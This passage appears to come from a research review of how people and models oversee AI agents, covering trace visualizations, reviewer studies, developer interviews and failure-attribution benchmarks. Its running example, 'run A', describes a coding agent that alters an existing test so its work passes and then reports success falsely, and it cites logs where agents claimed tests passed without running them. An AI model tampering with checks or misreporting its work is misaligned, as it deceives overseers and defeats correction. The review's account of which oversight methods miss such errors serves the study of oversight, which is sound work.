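|---|---|---|
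| 80% | 90% | 76% |
| 40% | 90% | 48% |
| 80% | 50% | 44% |

In the last two rows, the readers would have done better without the program.

Evidence from medicine suggests that this can happen. For *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues had 20 people read 60 sets of mammograms with a program's prompts and 19 others read the same sets without them. The researchers deliberately included many cancers that the program got wrong. The group with prompts detected significantly fewer cancers, and the difference was largest for cancers the program had failed to prompt correctly. A typical set of cases would contain fewer such errors, so the experiment doesn't show that prompts do harm overall.

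### Tests with security analysts

Network security analysts look for rare attacks among ordinary events, so studies of their work are some of the closest comparisons to reviewing agents' logs. In *Results and Lessons Learned from a User Study of Display Effectiveness*, Garneau, Erbacher and colleagues asked 24 experienced analysts to identify intrusion attempts as quickly and accurately as possible, using a table and two graphical displays. Another analyst had invented the alerts for the study. Participants were slightly faster with one of the graphical displays, a node-link diagram, than with the table and about as accurate, but they preferred the table.

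In this direct test of finding attacks, the visualization gave analysts only a small speed advantage over tables. Their experience with tables may have narrowed the gap, but agent developers are also used to reading text.

Rasmussen, Ehrlich and colleagues found a larger benefit in *Nimble Cybersecurity Incident Management through Visualization and Defensible Recommendations*. Eighteen professional analysts judged security alerts, using either a table or a graph of the machines involved. Some also saw a program's recommendations, with reasons based on how analysts had handled earlier alerts. Both the graph and the explained recommendations improved accuracy.

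However, another program had already found the suspicious moments for the analysts, picking out 164 alerts from eight days of network activity. The researchers attached a short stretch of related events to each alert, 107 on average, and the analysts decided what kind of incident it was. This is like giving someone steps 5 to 7 of run A and asking what happened. The graph also left out the timing of events, so its success isn't evidence that timelines help.

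Results from less experienced users are mixed. *An evaluation of visual and textual network analysis tools* (2011) reports that people were significantly more accurate on well-defined tasks with a visual tool than with a textual one. They also had more insights in open-ended exploration, but a person can have several insights about a log and still miss the attack. Rasmussen and colleagues describe a study by Thompson and others in which participants, mostly students, did an intrusion-detection task faster and more confidently with command-line tools than with a visualization, though they liked being able to see the overall activity and spot unusual behaviour in the visualization.

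### Compressed pictures of user activity

An insider threat is an employee or other trusted user who misuses their access. *Crush Your Data with ViC2ES Then CHISSL Away* (Arendt, Franklin and colleagues, 2018) presents four compressed pictures of a user's day, designed to help analysts of insider threats learn what each user normally does. Each picture arranges small icons in a grid and saves space either by binning, which groups events together, or by run-length encoding, which replaces a series of identical events with one event and a count.

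Run-length encoding would leave run A unchanged, because no two neighbouring steps have the same type. If binning kept only the number of events of each type in each 80-second period, the second half of run A would show one edit, one test and one report but not their order, so a reader couldn't tell whether the agent had tested its last edit.

In the first experiment, participants used each design for perceptual tasks, such as choosing the most and least similar activities. In the second, they used one design for eleven reasoning tasks inside CHISSL, a tool that learns from its users' judgements. Participants preferred a high level of aggregation but made the fewest errors with a low level.

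The experiments compared the designs only with each other, so they show which amount of compression worked best, not whether any design beat a plain log. Choosing the least similar day is close to finding a rare one, but it doesn't involve deciding whether the user did anything forbidden. The experiment by Ruddle and colleagues also tested judgments of similarity, asking people which sequence was more like a target. People's preferences were a poor guide to their performance, as in van der Linden and colleagues' study of process diagrams.

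### Studies that measured satisfaction

Other studies evaluate anomaly displays without testing whether people find more anomalies. In *Developing Visualisations to Enhance an Insider Threat Product*, Graham, Kukla and colleagues (2021) refined their design with feedback from people who used the software, then demonstrated it on example scenarios. These methods can show that a display suits its users' work, but the demonstration doesn't test detection because whoever prepares a scenario already knows where the risky activity is.

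*EventBox* (Montana, Magallanes and colleagues, 2025) went further by measuring accuracy and time as 3 experts and 18 novice analysts completed set tasks. Participants also answered a questionnaire about whether the display saved time, gave insight, conveyed the essence of the data and inspired confidence. Their accuracy was high, but the study tested no other display for comparison. The experts praised the tool's efficiency in finding outliers, while the novices found it hard to learn.

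EventBox groups events by type and marks an event as an outlier if its duration is far outside the middle half of its group's durations. In our set, 98 of the 102 edits took 40 seconds, so EventBox would mark the four shorter ones. Two of those are the tampering, and the other two are honest first attempts. A reader who opened all four would find the tampering and might rate the display highly, but only because those edits happened to be short. EventBox would not have marked a 40-second edit to the test file.

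## Do people reviewing an agent's run notice its mistakes?

In the trials of AgentStepper and AgentGUI, participants either knew that a run had failed or looked up particular facts. Reviewers more often have to decide whether to accept a finished result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people make this decision in three studies with 12 participants each. All of them worked at a large technology firm and had experience with agents.

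The reviewers checked the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft program in which an agent browses the web and runs code for its user. The display shows the agent's plan, describes each action in text, and summarises groups of actions. It also keeps screenshots, which the user can open from the text.

### Wrong results despite a full record

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. They could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again. These are the results, without the attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors:

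| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Add a pizza to an online cart | 1 of 9 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe website | 5 of 10 |
| Calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

In the one failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the log that the agent had added three items and believed it, but the cart held only two.

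In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The share of wrong results therefore includes errors that people noticed but couldn't fix. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

Many participants focused on the final answer, and some checked further only if it looked unlikely. A reviewer with that habit wouldn't check further on a plausible result like run A's.

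### Three shorter displays

Participants had complained that the trace was long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three summaries for the second study:

- The **flowchart** has a node for each important action and arrows for their order.
- The **citation** display explains the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that open the relevant screenshots.
- The **specification** lists the requirements the answer has to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent met, and the assumptions the agent made.

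The researchers made the summaries by hand and followed the trace even where it was wrong. They ticked a requirement if, according to the trace, the agent had met it.

Participants imagined returning to a finished task and judged whether the answer was correct. With each design, they saw two wrong answers and one right one, and they could always open the full trace.

| Design | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time on wrong answers |
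|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 427 s |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 294 s |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 542 s |

The flowchart, which most resembles the graphs in agent trace viewers, did worst at exposing errors. No participant ranked it first for checking an answer. On average, participants ranked the full trace best for checking, although they liked it least overall.

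The ranking of the designs is far from certain. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.14 for the difference between the flowchart and the specification, even if we treat every judgement as independent. Each design also had its own tasks, so one hard question could have put the flowchart last. After the sessions had begun but before they analysed the results, the researchers decided to count "insufficient information" as a correct response for some tasks.

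### Faster, but no more errors found

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the ordinary trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it highlighted the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong, and the researchers balanced the tasks and their order. Participants had a soft limit of five minutes per answer and could use any web resources.

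| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' *g* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when they caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when they missed an error, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The small gain in correct judgements came entirely from participants accepting more of the right answers. They accepted 22 of 24 right answers with the ordinary trace and all 24 with the new interface. They caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface.

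More worryingly, people who accepted an answer with the new interface were about as confident when it was wrong (4.82 on average) as when it was right (4.71). With the ordinary trace, their confidence averaged 3.64 for wrong answers and 5.05 for right ones. With the new interface, then, a colleague could not have used a reviewer's confidence to guess which answers needed a second look.

### What twelve people can show

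Hedges' *g* expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations, so that measures with different units can be compared:

g = (M₁ − M₂)/s × (1 − 3/(4d − 1))

- M₁ and M₂ are the averages with the new interface and the ordinary trace.
- s is the standard deviation, pooled across both groups.
- d is the number of observations minus two. The factor that contains it shrinks the estimate slightly, because small samples tend to exaggerate such differences.

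Participants caught 13 errors with each display, which gives 24 degrees of freedom for comparing the time they took. The 41-second difference between displays is 0.67 standard deviations, or 0.65 after correcting for the small sample. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The overall accuracy figure uses a related formula for people who tried both displays.

The intervals matter more than these labels. The interval for time runs from about a minute and a half faster to a few seconds slower. For confidence after a missed error, the lower end of the interval is barely above zero. That comparison uses 11 judgements from each display, and the formula treats them as independent, although at most 12 people made them. The difference in confidence is also the largest of several that the researchers calculated for subgroups, and the largest of several noisy estimates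 tends to be an overestimate.

The catch rates were identical, but the study was too small to rule out an effect of the new interface on accuracy. With 24 wrong answers per display, the interface could plausibly have raised or lowered the true rate by as much as 28 percentage points.

The 54% catch rate also doesn't carry over directly to everyday reviewing. Half the answers were wrong, so participants had more reason to keep looking than a reviewer who rarely sees a fault. Many also did the task themselves in the browser, and some said they wouldn't make that effort in daily life. But the time limit may have made participants stop earlier than they would have for something important.

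### Does a reasonable process pass for proof?

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that people miss errors because they take a reasonable process as proof of a correct result. Six of the 12 participants in the second study defended a wrong answer this way. One wrote that the agent's steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct." The flowchart emphasizes the process most, and people caught the fewest errors with it.

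A reviewer could easily make the same mistake with a flowchart of run A, because the error is within one step, and a competent programmer might follow the same sequence.

In the third study, four participants cited the plan's reasonableness as a reason for a correct judgement, and two cited it for an incorrect one. Looking at the process helped some people find errors. One participant realised that the agent, which had to find places reviewed by parents, had never checked whether a reviewer had a child. People may decide first and explain afterwards, so their written reasons are weak evidence of what persuaded them.

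Other explanations fit parts of the results:

- **Effort.** People spent longest with the specification and opened the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation display. Extra checking could explain the specification's lead. It doesn't explain why people caught more errors with the citation display than with the flowchart, since they spent less time on it.
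- **The presence of evidence.** Four participants trusted a wrong answer because the display showed supporting material. Some hadn't opened all the screenshots.
- **Green ticks.** In the third study, participants cited a reasonable process less often than in the second, yet their confidence in wrong answers rose. The ticks may be responsible, because the interface showed one whenever the trace claimed success. One participant remarked that the system seemed "100% confident".

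The studies therefore make the proposed mechanism plausible but don't isolate it. A direct test would show people the same wrong answer with either a sensible-looking process or an odd one. If the mechanism is right, more people should accept the answer when the process looks sensible.

For run A, a specification could include the requirement "existing tests unchanged", which gives the reader something definite to check. However, if a program marked the requirement using the agent's own report, it might show a green tick even if the tests had changed. It would be better to check the test file against a stored fingerprint.

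### How developers review agents at work

People in these studies at least knew they were supposed to look for errors. To study ordinary practice, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 16 of whom used agents several times a week or more. They described four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result.

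They rarely watched, and most never deliberately read the agent's reasoning as it worked. The researchers suspect that this is because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Reviewing the result was the kind they discussed most, and they used four shortcuts to save time. Each would have trouble with run A:

| Shortcut | What could go wrong in run A |
|---|---|
| Treat the plan as an account of what the agent did | A plan to "fix the function and run the tests" doesn't mention changing a test |
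| Treat passing tests as proof that the code works | The tests pass because the agent changed them |
| Skim the output, the explanations and the summary of changes | The test file may look like one more routine change |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar matters | A reader who doesn't know what the test should expect may accept the new version |

Not everyone relied on shortcuts. One developer said he read and approved every line of code. Another asked the agent to diagram how data flows through a large set of changes, to check that the main parts were present and connected. Such a diagram can make code easier to follow, but it comes from the agent whose work the developer is checking.

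The interviews took place in July and August 2025. The researchers and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft. The interviews show which shortcuts experienced users admit to taking, but not how often those shortcuts cause them to miss an error.

A separate analysis of logs gives reason to doubt the first shortcut. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* compares what coding agents planned, did and reported in 5,851 real sessions. In sessions with a stated plan, agents did not carry out 28% of the planned steps, on average. The final report referred to about one action in eleven. Much of that omission is unavoidable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. But some of the claims had no support in the log. For example, one agent reported that all tests had passed when it had searched the test files but not run them.

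The more an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log. A reviewer who compares the report with the plan may therefore be reassured that they agree, although the agent did something else. A language model extracted the plans and claims, and its plan extractions were reasonably accurate in a sample the researchers checked by hand. The comparison also sorts every action into one of six broad types, so a fix to the code and a change to a test would count as the same type.

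### Avoiding mistakes and correcting them

Developers put much of their effort into planning, and some experimental evidence supports this. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites. They compared four oversight strategies that differed in how people delegated the work and how closely they stayed involved.

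The strategy affected how often people encountered problematic actions more reliably than how well they corrected them. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people using those strategies did not improve as much at stopping such actions once they were visible.

Participants' comments suggest that a stop button wasn't enough, because they also had to recognise when a decision was needed. This matches the first Magentic-UI study, in which participants could intervene at any time but often saw no reason to. A plan can reduce the number of errors that reach a reviewer, but the reviewer still needs a way to spot the rest.

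### Could a model point to the right step?

One way to help reviewers is to have a language model read the trace first and flag the steps that look wrong. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability. Four people with experience in software engineering and debugging labelled 841 errors in 148 agent traces, taking 30 to 40 minutes per trace. Some traces came from GAIA and the rest from SWE-bench, whose tasks are software repairs. Each label gives the error's category, such as a formatting error or a failure to follow instructions, and the span where it occurred.

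A model has to produce a similar list. Its joint accuracy is the share of its reported errors that match a human label in both place and category, according to Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*. They report much higher scores than the original ones:

| Method | GAIA traces | SWE-bench traces |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the whole trace (2025) | 18.3% | 5.0% |
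| GPT-5.4 reads the whole trace (2026) | 14.6% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4 judges one span at a time (2026) | 61.6% | 63.8% |

In the last method, GPT-5.4 judges each model call and tool call separately, with some context from neighbouring spans. It scores each span on qualities such as whether the output follows the instructions, with a reason for each score. A span fails if a score is too low, and by default every span above it in the tree fails too. A second set of checks covers the agent's work as a whole, to catch problems that no single span would reveal, such as repeated searches.

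The same model did far better when it examined the trace in pieces, so how a trace is presented seems to matter for models as well as people. But Madvil and colleagues were testing their own company's framework, and another language model translated its verdicts into TRAIL's categories. That translation can't explain the whole gain, because the share of flags in the right place also rose, from 29% to 82% on the GAIA traces.

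Joint accuracy defined in this way doesn't count the errors a model never reports. Errors are also common in TRAIL's traces, where 575 of the 1,987 spans contain at least one. A model can therefore miss any given error and still score well on TRAIL, whereas a reviewer of run A is looking for a single bad edit.

### When the last step is a good guess

Other benchmarks measure how well methods find the one step that caused a failure. On Who&When, a set of failed runs by teams of agents, the first methods found the right step in 25.5% of cases in one part and 8.8% in the other. *CodeTracer* (2026) introduces a larger set of 4,354 coding-agent runs, labeled with the incorrect steps and the stage critical to the failure.

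High scores on such tests can be misleading because the labelled step is often the last one, as Naagarajan and Streif (2026) point out in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. On their data, a rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. In most of the failures, a customer-service agent gave up, and the label marked the point where it did so. Only 66 of 596 failures had an earlier action that demonstrably made success impossible, and the rule did about as well as chance on those.

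They therefore recommend reporting how much a method adds:

lift = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best rule that ignores the content

The program in *RecordRoute* (2026) found the exact step in 82% of cases from sets of tasks it hadn't trained on, and it beat the last-step rule on all 16 sets. With unfamiliar agent programs, its accuracy over all cases fell to 49.0%, slightly below the last-step rule's 49.4%, so a team that switches to a new agent might gain little from it.

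For run A, the last-step rule would pick the false report at step 8. A reader who checked that report against the earlier steps might work back to the edit, so a near miss can still be useful. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) therefore also counts guesses within five steps of the labelled one, and by that measure its program succeeds in 72.8% of cases. A guess that close would greatly narrow the search in a run of 500 steps, but in run A every step is within five steps of the edit, so any guess would count as a success.

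These methods usually start from a run already known to have failed. Run A has a passing score, so a model would first have to flag it as suspicious. When Naagarajan and Streif asked a language model whether each run had succeeded, it called 99% of them failures. A monitor based on the agent's internal activity did better, with an AUROC of 0.79, but it needs access to the model's internals. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the monitor to decide which runs people should review first, because most of its alarms would be false if failures were rare.

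### People working with flags

All these scores compare a program's answer with a label, so they don't show what a reader would do with the flag. The closest evidence about people is the third Magentic-UI study, which used highlights and coloured marks to direct readers to particular steps. The researchers added these by hand, which avoided the mistakes an automatic version might make. Readers still caught no more errors, but they found the ones they caught faster.

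An independent flag could be more useful than those marks, which repeated the trace's own claims. If a model flagged step 6 of run A and explained that the agent had changed an existing test against its instructions, the reader could confirm this by opening one edit. A flag on step 4, the honest first attempt, could instead lead the reader to think they had found the problem and stop looking. A trial to measure how often each happens would have to include wrong and missing flags, as the mammography experiment did, and count the errors people found with and without flags.
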